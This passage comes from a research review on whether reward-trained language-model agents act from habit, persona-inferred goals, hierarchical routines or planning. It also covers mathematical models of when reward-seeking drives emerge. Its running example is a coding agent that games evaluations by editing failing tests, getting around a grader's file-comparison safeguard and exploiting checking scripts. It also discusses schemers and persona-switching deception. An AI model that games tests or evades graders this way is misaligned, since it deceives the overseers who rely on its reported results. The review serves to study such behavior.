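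An agent of this kind can pass both standard tests, as a planner would, because a corner-cutter who wanted credit would stop editing once the credit was gone and would try something else once the edits no longer worked. Unlike a planner, it should edit less often when the context starts to imply someone else, such as a meticulous maintainer of medical software, even though the task, the tests and the scoring are the same.

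Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, write the theory as a formula much like the one above and separate selecting a character from carrying out what that character would do. They stress that this separation describes the model's behavior and does not require separate parts inside the network. They also make the testable assumption that once the task and the character are fixed, the wording that called up the character has no further effect on what the model does.

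### How much a character explains

Marks and colleagues doubt that the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character inside it. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to hide them. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to change its personality whenever the user seems bored.

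Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think characters explain most of the behavior. Training after pretraining may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing its ability to simulate characters is an easy way to fit what that training rewards. But they note that networks have learned chess and Go from reward alone. Reward training can therefore create goal pursuit that doesn't come from a character, and they expect more opportunities for this as developers expand reward training.

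One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest version of the theory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message with the result of a coin flip. Heads meant that the Assistant would work out a dice probability, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model typically gave each about 50% in such cases. We would not expect a neutral simulator's prediction of the user's coin flip to depend on the Assistant's preferences. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but the result is also consistent with the network itself having acquired those preferences.

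*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, accepts the theory as roughly true but argues that it is incomplete. A reasoning model can propose an answer, write "wait", propose a different one and then pick the best. Reward training improves both proposing and picking, and neither requires a character, though a character can influence both. In the essay's example, a robot on its way to the coffee machine finds a baby in its path. A friendly character would not propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could keep a friendly character while reward training taught it to pick whichever answer passes the tests.

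### Routines chosen for their results

The third mixed account dates back to William James. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* recounts his view that people deliberate only now and then, mainly to choose and launch habitual actions. Similarly, the upper level of a hierarchical policy selects a skill based on its expected result, and the skill then runs on local cues until it ends.

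Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a skill an option and define it by the situations in which it can start, a policy for acting while it runs, and the probability that it ends in each situation. In their example of opening a door, the option can start when a door is present, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it ends when the door is open.

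The upper level picks skill k with probability μ(k | s), and the skill then picks actions with its own policy π_k(a | s). The value of starting skill k is

Q(s, k) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′)]

where n is the number of steps the skill takes, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards along the way, s′ is the situation in which it ends and V(s′) is the value of that situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The upper level compares these totals and doesn't have to consider the individual steps.

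This can save a lot of computation. Sutton and colleagues tested it on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, with the goal in one of the doorways. When the planning method could use skills for walking to a doorway, it found the best route from every square in two rounds of calculation. After two rounds with only single steps, it had assigned values only to squares within two steps of the goal.

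The coding agent might have one skill for repairing a function, another for editing a test and a third for reporting a failure. When a test keeps failing, the upper level compares the likely results and picks the editing skill. The agent then opens the file, finds the failing line, replaces the expected value, saves the file and reruns the tests. The output of each command triggers the next. If a message saying that test results no longer count arrives after the agent has opened the file, the agent still finishes the edit. It takes the message into account only when the routine ends and the upper level chooses again.

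This delay depends on how often the upper level checks. Sutton and colleagues also describe agents that, at every step, compare the value of continuing a skill with the value of choosing a new one, and prove that interrupting the skill whenever a new choice is worth more never makes the agent worse off. An agent that checks this often would stop in the middle of an edit, just as a planner would.

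A hierarchy may also be only a stage in training. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies agents that can take a "thought action", which leaves the world unchanged but can switch the agent to another policy it already contains. In one example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has a default policy that walks away from the goal and an alternative policy that walks toward it. After one round of improvement, the agent always thinks first, which switches it to the better policy. After four rounds it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it walks straight to the goal without thinking.

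They prove that the best possible policy never takes a thought action in such a setting, because thinking delays the reward. Their proof assumes that a thought takes as much time as an action, and real training doesn't reach the best possible policy. Still, an agent that at first weighs its alternatives and chooses to edit a test could later edit it without weighing them. An experimenter would then reach opposite conclusions from testing the agent early and late in training.

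### A table of predictions

The table below lists predictions derived from the formulas, not measurements. They apply to an agent with frozen weights that regularly edits failing tests and believes what the experimenter tells it. The outcome is credit for passing the tests.

| Change | Fixed habit | Outcome-sensitive habit | Context-inferred goal pursuit | Hierarchical policy | General planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
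| The outcome loses its value | keeps editing | stops | stops if the character wanted that outcome | does not start the routine | stops |
| Editing stops producing the outcome, and the model is told | keeps editing | keeps editing | tries what the character would try next | picks another routine | works out another way |
| The cue is removed | stops | stops | continues if the context still implies the character | picks a routine whose cues remain | continues by other means |
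| The outcome loses its value in the middle of the routine | finishes the routine | stops at the next step | stops at the next step, as the character would | finishes the routine, then chooses again | stops at the next step |
| The implied character changes, the task stays the same | no change | no change | changes | no change | no change |
| The base model is tested | edits only as often as its text suggests | the same, whatever the goal | edits when the context implies a character who would | has some of the routines but does not choose them by score | no prediction |
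| The environment is unfamiliar | no carry-over | carries over to similar situations only | pursues the character's goal by that character's usual means | recombines old routines | pursues the same outcome by new means |

Removing the outcome's value separates a fixed habit from all the other policies, which respond to the outcome's current value. For context-inferred goal pursuit, the prediction depends on the character. A corner-cutter who wanted the credit would stop editing, but a character who enjoys seeing every test pass would continue.

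**Editing stops producing the outcome.** The goal is still worth having, so an outcome-sensitive habit receives the same g as before and produces the same action. A planner recalculates P(o | s, a), finds that an edit can no longer lead to a pass, and looks for another method. Context-inferred goal pursuit predicts a similar result, because a person who had just learned that editing no longer works would also try something else.

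The model can see the experimenter's message, which complicates the test. If some graders in training restored the test files, and the model could see this, it may have learned a stored response to exactly that message. The test therefore needs an obstacle that the model never encountered in training.

The entry for a hierarchical policy holds if the upper level predicts the result of each routine afresh. If the upper level instead relies on Q(s, k) values stored during training, it picks the editing routine again and looks like an outcome-sensitive habit. If the change is inside the routine, such as saving a file now requiring an unfamiliar command, the upper level may choose correctly while the routine fails halfway through, whereas a planner would work out the new command.

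The experimenter must remove the cue but keep the outcome achievable. For example, a colleague's note could say in ordinary prose that two checks fail, and the expected values could be in a spreadsheet instead of a test file. Neither kind of habit has a stored response to this situation, so the behavior stops under both unless the situation looks enough like the original. A planner predicts that changing the spreadsheet would produce a pass. A hierarchical policy can make that change only if it has a routine for changing spreadsheets.

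Context-inferred goal pursuit should continue unless the cue itself implied the character. For instance, a log full of failing tests late in a long session may suggest a frustrated programmer, while a polite note may not. The experimenter could check whether the cue had this effect by adding other signs of frustration to the note.

**The outcome loses its value in the middle of the routine.** This is the best test for a hierarchical policy. A fixed habit also runs to the end, so the experimenter should send the message that devalues the outcome at two different times. If the message comes before the routine, an agent with a hierarchical policy never starts it. If the message comes just after the agent opens the test file, the agent completes the remaining commands and then does something else. The later the message comes in the routine, the fewer of its commands the agent should issue afterward.

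Balleine and Dezfouli expect action sequences to produce "capture errors", in which an animal completes a familiar sequence although it is now pursuing something else. They also cite a study in which devaluing the food had less effect on rats' lever presses when the rats went straight to the food tray afterward than when they did not. In the two-stage gambling task, people's second key press took less than 379 milliseconds when it completed a rewarded sequence, but more than 437 milliseconds when it did not. Counting the commands a language model issues after the message would be a rough substitute for measuring reaction times.

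**If the implied character changes**, only context-inferred goal pursuit predicts that the agent will behave differently. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to test this. It measured the language model Gemma-3-27B's preferences over the same 500 tasks under fifteen character descriptions and without any description. An experimenter could use such measurements to confirm that a description has changed the character, then check whether the rate of test-editing changes too.

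The description must not contain instructions. "A careful engineer who never touches the tests" contains one, so an outcome-sensitive habit or a planner might also respond to it. A better comparison would use biographical details that suggest carefulness without mentioning tests, rules or rewards.

**The base model is tested.** Some programmers edit failing tests and write about it, so any base model may occasionally produce such an edit. Context-inferred goal pursuit makes the stronger prediction that the edits will depend on which person the context implies is acting and what that person knows. In a story about a contractor who wants to be paid by Friday, the base model should have the contractor edit the test, then try something else after learning that the client restores the test file. If reward training built the behavior as a habit, the base model should show no such pattern.

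A hierarchical policy could inherit its skills from pretraining and learn only to choose between them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about mathematical and other reasoning. In its comparisons, steering the base model on about 5–12% of the tokens in each problem closed most of the gap with models trained by reinforcement learning. The general planner has no entry because its definition covers what it computes but not where the ability came from.

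**The environment is unfamiliar.** A hierarchical policy can reach only the states its skills lead to. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a doorway to the middle of a room, the agent could not reach it using only its skills for walking to doorways, so it also needed single steps. A planner can use methods it has never tried. Context-inferred goal pursuit should lead to the methods used by the kind of person the context implies, including asking for help or giving up. In the finance department, a corner-cutting character would probably adjust a figure to make the totals agree, while a planner might find an exploit in the checking script that no bookkeeper would think of.

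### How the accounts can nest

The three mixed accounts answer partly different questions. Context-inferred goal pursuit is about where the goal comes from, and the other two are about how a goal leads to action. A single agent could therefore fit more than one of them. The character could set the goal, an upper level could choose a routine that serves it, and the routine could run on cues:

π(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_k μ(k | x, z) · π_k(a | x)

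This formula applies at the start of a routine. Once a routine is running, it determines the actions until it ends. An agent like this would edit fewer tests when the context implied a careful maintainer. But if the signs of a careful maintainer appeared only after it had opened the test file, it would finish the edit first. It would behave as the pure character account predicts in one test and as the pure hierarchical account predicts in another, without contradiction. The routines could also take g as an input, which would make them outcome-sensitive habits that a change of value could alter or stop partway through.

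An experiment with much simpler networks shows that training on prediction alone can produce some components of outcome-seeking. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited colored locations in a set order. The agents moved on a grid in one version and controlled a simulated four-legged robot in the other. The training data contained no rewards or goal labels. On the grid, a simple classifier could still identify the agent's current target from the network's internal activity. The classifier became more accurate as the network saw more of the agent's movements, so the network had inferred the goal from context.

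Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller for each target, which steered the network toward that target by adjusting activity in the middle of the network. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the network to complete longer tasks with the targets in new orders, without retraining it. They also built a higher-level network that learned, without labels, to produce these controllers and switch between them. Applying reinforcement learning to this higher-level network solved tasks with rare rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole network failed to solve.

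The predictor thus contained usable skills before any reward training, and an upper level could learn from reward how to combine them. But the researchers added that upper level themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward training would create one in a language model. A language model's goals are also far more varied than the colored locations used as goals in the experiment.

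The nesting can also be reversed, so that an upper level selects characters as if they were skills. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is dishonest, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system as a whole still deceives the user in a way that studying either character alone would not reveal.

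### What would count against each account

An outcome-sensitive habit cannot produce a solution to a new obstacle. Suppose the coding agent learns that the grader now compares the test file with a copy kept elsewhere, a safeguard that never appeared in its training. If the agent immediately stops editing the test file and tries a method that gets around the safeguard, a stored response to the goal cannot fully explain its behavior. It would also be evidence against this account if the agent ignored a kind of goal change that was common in training.

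Context-inferred goal pursuit is harder to refute, because almost any behavior fits some character. Marks and colleagues list what exactly a persona is as an open question. To test the account, an experimenter has to identify the character from other behavior before looking at how often the model edits tests. If descriptions that clearly change the model's other preferences leave its editing rate the same, the editing probably doesn't depend on the character. Two descriptions that produced the same preferences on hundreds of other tasks but very different editing rates would also count against the account. Unless those tasks had missed a relevant trait, the wording would be affecting the behavior directly, which Zhang and colleagues' formula rules out.

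The clearest evidence against a hierarchical policy would be an agent that stops at the next command wherever in the routine the message arrives, because no stretch of its behavior would run without regard to its result. A defender could reply that the upper level checks at every step, as in the interruptible agents of Sutton and colleagues. But the account would then lose the delay that distinguished it from a planner, and its defenders would need other evidence of separate skills, such as routines that fail when a single step inside them changes.

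## Mathematical models of when reward training favors a general drive over local skills

The three mixed accounts describe what a trained policy might look like, but they don't explain which kind tends to result from training. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of training in which a general drive, such as reward-seeking, competes with skills that each work in one kind of task. The outcome depends heavily on how varied the training is and on what the policy already does when training starts.

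### Different motives, one training record

Mallen and Shlegeris's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is more a way of reasoning than a set of equations. It analyzes cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence what the model does. Some patterns are as narrow as Turner's trash-grasping rule. Others are motivations, which favor actions the model believes will lead to some result. Training strengthens whichever patterns lead to high scores, so it can favor reward-seekers, schemers with long-term goals, or kludges of narrow motives.

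Suppose training consists of 100 coding tasks, ten of which have incorrect tests. An agent that only wants to write correct code passes 90. A reward-seeker and a schemer both pass all 100. So does a kludge that combines a motive to write correct code with a rule to edit any test that contradicts the specification. These last three agents cannot be distinguished by their scores.

Since all three kinds are about equally favored, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) concludes that other factors must determine which one emerges. One is simplicity, since a single general goal may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. Another is speed, which favors narrow rules. A schemer must also track whether scoring well still serves its larger goal. If this tracking never changes the schemer's behavior in training, it may disappear, leaving a plain reward-seeker.

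Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the highest possible score. Many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. They also point out that a model with a general motive could use fast, context-specific rules to pursue its goal. Such a model would look much like a hierarchical policy, rather than a pure planner or a kludge.

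Their definition of a motivation is broad enough to include wanting a closing bracket after every opening one. They see this breadth as an advantage because it puts habits and far-reaching goals on one scale. The drawback is that the model doesn't predict where on that scale an agent will end up, or how varied training must be before it favors a general motive over a kludge.

### A drive and a skill in one environment

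Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, turns part of this reasoning into equations. The model sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If p is the chance that it reasons about reward, r its average score when it does, and l its average score when it doesn't, then its expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·l

Meinke calls r the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. Meinke loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of environments and acts on that reasoning. The drive is therefore partly a habit itself. Within an attempt, the model pursues an outcome, but reinforcement determines how often it does so.

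To see how training changes p, it helps to work with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Expected reward rises by r − l for each unit of p, by 1 − p for each unit of l and by p for each unit of r. If training follows the slope of expected reward, it therefore pushes on the three log-odds as follows:

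push on p: p(1 − p)(r − l)

push on l: (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

push on r: p·r(1 − r)

The general drive grows only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage, and its growth rate is limited by how often the model already reasons this way. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), and scores 0.6 when it does (r) and 0.4 when it doesn't (l). If p, r and l all have the same learning rate, the push on the drive is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The push on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as large. The local skill soon overtakes the reward-seeking skill, which has barely improved because the model rarely uses it. From then on r − l is negative, and training makes reasoning about reward rarer, even though it scored higher at the start.

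The drive can still win in a single environment if its advantage is large and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without any initial advantage if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. One commenter on Meinke's post suggests that it might improve that quickly because thinking about how an attempt will be scored could lead a model to try strategies it would otherwise miss. The commenter adds that narrow drives might instead make the best strategies easier to find.

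### How many environments it takes

Training on many environments can change the result, because what a model learns in one may transfer to others. Suppose there are N environments with the starting values above, and that learning to reason about reward in one makes the model equally inclined to do so in all the others, while local skills do not transfer. The drive then receives N small pushes at once, while each local skill receives only its own. The total push on the drive equals the push on a local skill when N × 0.00198 = 0.2376, or N = 120.

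That figure compares only starting rates. The drive's advantage shrinks as the local skills improve, so a drive that starts at the same rate as the local skills can still lose out to them. Solving the same equations through to the end of training shows that, with 120 environments, the model never reasons about reward in more than 2% of attempts. The drive takes over only with close to 300 environments.

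Meinke uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It rises as the starting value of p falls. In the example, the initial push on the drive is almost proportional to p, so a drive that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. This relationship is a straight line on a log-log plot.

Meinke's calculations also gave a roughly straight line for identical environments. So did simulations in which environments differed in their starting values, in how fast skills improved and in how similar they were to one another. The slope was much the same across three arrangements of the environments. In these simulations, reasoning about reward had to give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as the local skills.

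This result depends on the condition about transfer. If learning to repair one program makes a model just as good at repairing all the others, the pushes on the local skill add up too, and the ratio returns to 120 to 1 regardless of the number of programs. A thousand similar repair tasks could therefore strengthen reward-seeking less than a few dozen tasks that share only a grader.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model can learn separate specialists, with a thin layer that routes each input to the right one, when environments are easy to tell apart and reward conflicting traits. Adding environments might then produce more specialists instead of strengthening a general drive. In Meinke's terms, such a model learns to reason about reward only in the environments where doing so increases its reward, so the drive doesn't transfer and the small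 pushes toward it never add up.

### When the drive works through the skills

Meinke lists several unrealistic assumptions: every attempt counts as either reward-seeking or not, a single number represents the tendency to seek reward, and transfer between environments is additive. The most important assumption for mixed accounts is that the two skills are independent, so practicing a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the language model's performance when it does think about reward. But a coding agent that seeks reward still has to write code, and it will do that better if it has learned to program. Meinke notes that letting local learning raise r as well would make it easier for reward-seeking to prevail over local skills.

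In a hierarchical policy the two skills depend on each other by design, since the upper level can score only by launching routines. Suppose its choice of routine rescues a third of the attempts in which the local skill alone would have failed:

r = l + (1 − l)/3

With l = 0.4 this gives r = 0.6, as before. When l rises to 0.9, r is about 0.93. The advantage falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 but never becomes negative, so training never weakens the drive. In a single environment the effect soon becomes too weak to matter, but weak effects can add up across many environments. The drive and the skills also no longer compete, because an attempt that begins with reasoning about reward also exercises the routines.

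Another commenter objects that a drive which depends on local skills shouldn't develop at all if it carries any penalty, since improving the skills would raise the score with less of one. If a penalty on long reasoning takes 0.05 off the score whenever the model thinks about its grader, rescuing a third of the failures raises the net score only while l is below 0.85. The drive would therefore grow early in training and shrink later, much as Hanna and Corrado's agent in the corridor stopped thinking once its default policy had improved.

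Meinke explains in the discussion of the post that the model separates thinking about the grading process from merely taking actions that score well. A commenter replies that this blends two distinctions, because an agent can plan ahead with or without treating the grading as something it can influence. For example, if a coding agent plans carefully to make its tests pass but never thinks about who scores them or how, the model counts this as local skill (l). Training that favors local skill in these equations could therefore still produce an agent that seeks outcomes rather than acting from habit.

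### When the starting point decides

The research group Geodesic studied what happens when two strategies earn exactly the same reward. In its model, training pushes on the log-weight of each strategy i by

πᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where πᵢ is the strategy's current probability, Rᵢ its reward and R̄ the average reward. Strategies with equal rewards differ only in the first factor, so the one that is already more common gets the larger push and pulls further ahead. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

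Suppose that, before training, a coding agent edits tests by rote in 10% of its attempts. In another 5%, it considers whether an edit will survive until grading and then makes it. Both strategies always pass, and the other 85% of attempts fail. The initial pushes are 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 for the rote strategy and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 for the foresight strategy. The equations predict that when 94% of attempts pass, the agent edits by rote in about 84% of attempts and with foresight in about 9%, so a ratio of 2 to 1 has become 9 to 1. If the starting shares had been reversed, foresight would have dominated, and the grader would have recorded the same rise in the pass rate.

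Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, however, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. The formula includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the best policy under that penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded strategies by the same factor. The effect of training on motives that score equally well may therefore depend on how strongly the developer restrains training.

Chance also matters, because real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic gave two equally rewarded strategies equal starting probabilities, some simulated runs favored one and some the other, depending on which the model sampled early. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced this variation between runs. Two copies of the same base model, trained on the same tasks, could in principle develop different motives by chance.

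A favorable start can also delay a hack without preventing it. In another version of the mathematical model, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack succeeds on all of them. If the hack starts out rare enough, the language model learns to do honest work first. But the push toward honest work disappears as the average reward approaches 0.8, while the hack keeps gaining because its reward is still 0.2 above average. With enough training, the hack takes over. A developer who stopped training before then would see a language model that seemed to have settled on honest work.

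Geodesic then applied the same equations to motives instead of actions, using an aligned and a misaligned motive that produced identical behavior in training but different behavior outside it. All the simulated runs looked the same during training, but only the one that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well afterward. Geodesic notes that this doesn't prove that language models learn this way. The mathematical model has only one task, so it can't show how variety in training would interact with the starting point.

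### Simplicity against performance

In the models so far, a strategy's complexity has no effect on how fast it spreads. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, show that complexity can outweigh performance. They analyze an idealized Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over possible policies and updates it after n attempts. Up to smaller terms, it prefers whichever group of similar policies has the lowest value of

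n·G + λ·ln n

Here G is the regret, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and it is low when many nearby settings of the network's weights perform almost equally well. The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to ln n, so a simpler policy with more regret can be preferred until n/ln n exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

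Elliott and colleagues apply this to agents trained on many environments. The best policy would recognize each environment and use a tailored response. But a general behavior, such as acquiring resources, may be simpler to represent than many tailored ones, so the agent could learn it instead, even though it scores worse.

For example, suppose each tailored response adds 5 to λ, while a general drive adds 200 in total and has 0.02 more regret. With 30 environments, the tailored responses add only 150, so they are simpler and have lower regret. With 100 environments, they add 500, and training favors the drive until n/ln n reaches 300/0.02 = 15,000, after about 180,000 attempts. More varied environments therefore favor the general drive, as in Meinke's model, but longer training on the same environments favors the tailored responses.

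Simplicity doesn't always favor the more general policy, though. Elliott and colleagues trained small networks to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The networks typically began by moving up or left at random. Many then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese only if it lay on a shortest path there, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 23 networks, the average estimate of λ rose from 31 to 107 to 562 over these three stages. Heading for the corner is much closer to a fixed habit than heading for the cheese, and it was also much simpler.

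When the cheese is in the corner, the second and third policies both do perfectly, so behavior cannot distinguish them. Using only such situations, Elliott and colleagues still obtained an average λ of 103 for networks that headed for the corner and 246 for those that headed for the cheese, though the second figure varied widely between networks. This kind of measurement could in principle distinguish two motives that produce the same training record.

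### Which predictions have faced a test

The grid experiment confirmed Elliott and colleagues' prediction that complexity should rise sharply whenever regret drops sharply. But their theorem concerns Bayesian learning, and they describe its relation to ordinary gradient training as an open question. Nobody has shown that training a language model on many tasks favors a general drive because that drive is simpler.

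Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove the rich-get-richer effect for an idealized mixture in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. When two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio between them keeps growing in favor of the one that started ahead. Their experiments with small language models don't test such ties, but a related claim that reward training selects whichever built-in policy scores best on the training tasks. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also provides evidence that the starting point matters. In that study, when a model rarely tried a useful alternative, reward training only sharpened its existing preference.

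Brown and Young (2026) tested a model of this general kind more broadly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training histories, and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The model, which had only a few variables, predicted the agents' behavior there. Goals that agents learned early could persist through later training, which supports the emphasis on starting conditions, but the experiment did not compare reasoning about reward with local skill.

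Critical diversity remains untested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that reward-seeking grew over one training run of OpenAI's o3, but they did not vary the number of environments. Meinke doubts that existing training runs could test the idea and proposes a smaller experiment. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and first train a language model to reason this way at a chosen rate. They would then apply reward training in each environment separately to measure how fast each skill improves and how well it transfers. Finally, they would apply reward training to increasingly large sets of environments. If the mathematical model is right, reward-seeking should need a lower starting rate to outcompete local skills as the sets grow.

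## Training experiments: what reward training amplifies, builds and leaves as routine

In the mathematical models, the result of reward training depends heavily on what the language model already does. Several groups have compared language models before and after training to find out what the training adds. Most studied reasoning strategies, such as ways of solving a math problem, rather than drives such as reward-seeking, so their results apply to what a model pursues only by analogy.

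### One attempt and many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Average accuracy can't settle this, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as one that never solves it. They therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

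1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for a single attempt and about 92% for 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did. An analysis of probabilities suggested that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions,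 by contrast, added new ones.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school math problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. Guesswork is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

If reward training only makes existing behavior more frequent, then a coding agent that edits failing tests comes from a base model that sometimes did so already. That would be equally consistent with context-inferred goal pursuit and a fixed habit. The base model may have been writing as a programmer who wants the tests to pass, or copying a series of commands common in its training text. Pass@k can't distinguish these explanations because it counts successes regardless of what produced them.

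### Matching strategies to problems

Reward training may make a strategy more common without strengthening it in every case. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. The arithmetic has only eleven numbers, each with a scrambled name, and counting past the last number wraps around to the first. In evaluation problems, the model has to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In inversion problems, it has to find the starting number from the result.

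A model can reason forward through the operations or backward from the end. Forward reasoning suits evaluation problems and backward reasoning suits inversion problems, though either can in principle solve both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught copies of the model with 2,048 worked solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture. They then applied reward training on longer problems, with the following effect on accuracy:

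| Reasoning in the worked solutions | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The models with one strategy never developed the other, and the forward-only model still solved only 11% of the inversion problems after reward training.

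Krishnamurthy and colleagues then changed the mix of problems. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to about 90%. The model solved nearly all problems of both types, because it used the strategy that suited each type. Someone who looked only at the share of forward reasoning would mistake this for reward training amplifying that strategy.

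Reward training also made existing strategies more reliable. The backward-only model went from solving 39% of the inversion problems to 96%, but only when the training problems were longer than those in the worked solutions. Training on problems of the original length slightly lowered the accuracy of both single-strategy models on long problems.

The routing looks as if an upper level chooses each skill for its result, but it could equally be a pair of habits, each triggered by wording that reveals the problem's type. An experimenter could distinguish these by writing an evaluation problem in the wording of an inversion problem. A model that picks strategies by their expected results should still reason forward, while one that responds to the wording should reason backward.

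### When a rare action catches on

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports experiments with a text game in which the player must open a locked chest. The key normally works four times out of five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, whose probability of switching to the hammer equaled the probability that the lock had changed, given the failures so far.

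When 5% of locks had changed, the base models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failed attempt with the key and 56% of the time after two. The hammer is the better choice only after the second failure. Reward training lowered the rate after one failure to 10% and raised the rate after two to 77%.

The trained models used the number of failures as evidence of whether the key could still work. A rule that only strengthened rewarded actions would have made the key more common at both points, because the key earned most of the rewards. The models could have done this without planning, since the base models had already learned from millions of games how often to switch after each number of failures, and a stored response to that number would produce the same behavior.

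The researchers also varied how often the scripted player switched to the alternative tool in time. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, the model learned it in none of 90 training runs, and reward training made it rarer. When the switch appeared more often, the model tended to learn it completely or not at all. In 138 of 210 runs, it learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in the test, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reward training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

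The researchers could predict which runs would learn the switch. Reward training compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so a model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch if the base model's behavior implied about 35 such groups during the run, and a 90% chance if it implied about 80. Among models that saw the switch in 1 in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training.

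Success with one obstacle therefore strengthened a general rule to try something else after repeated failure. This resembles Meinke's model of reward-seeking, in which small pushes toward a general tendency add up across environments. The comparison is limited because trying another tool is a strategy for one kind of puzzle, and the researchers did not vary how many kinds of obstacle there were.

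### Shortcuts that were missing before

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reward training can build something new. In its puzzle, fixed rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. If the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc*, which becomes *a*. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on chains of these single steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time.

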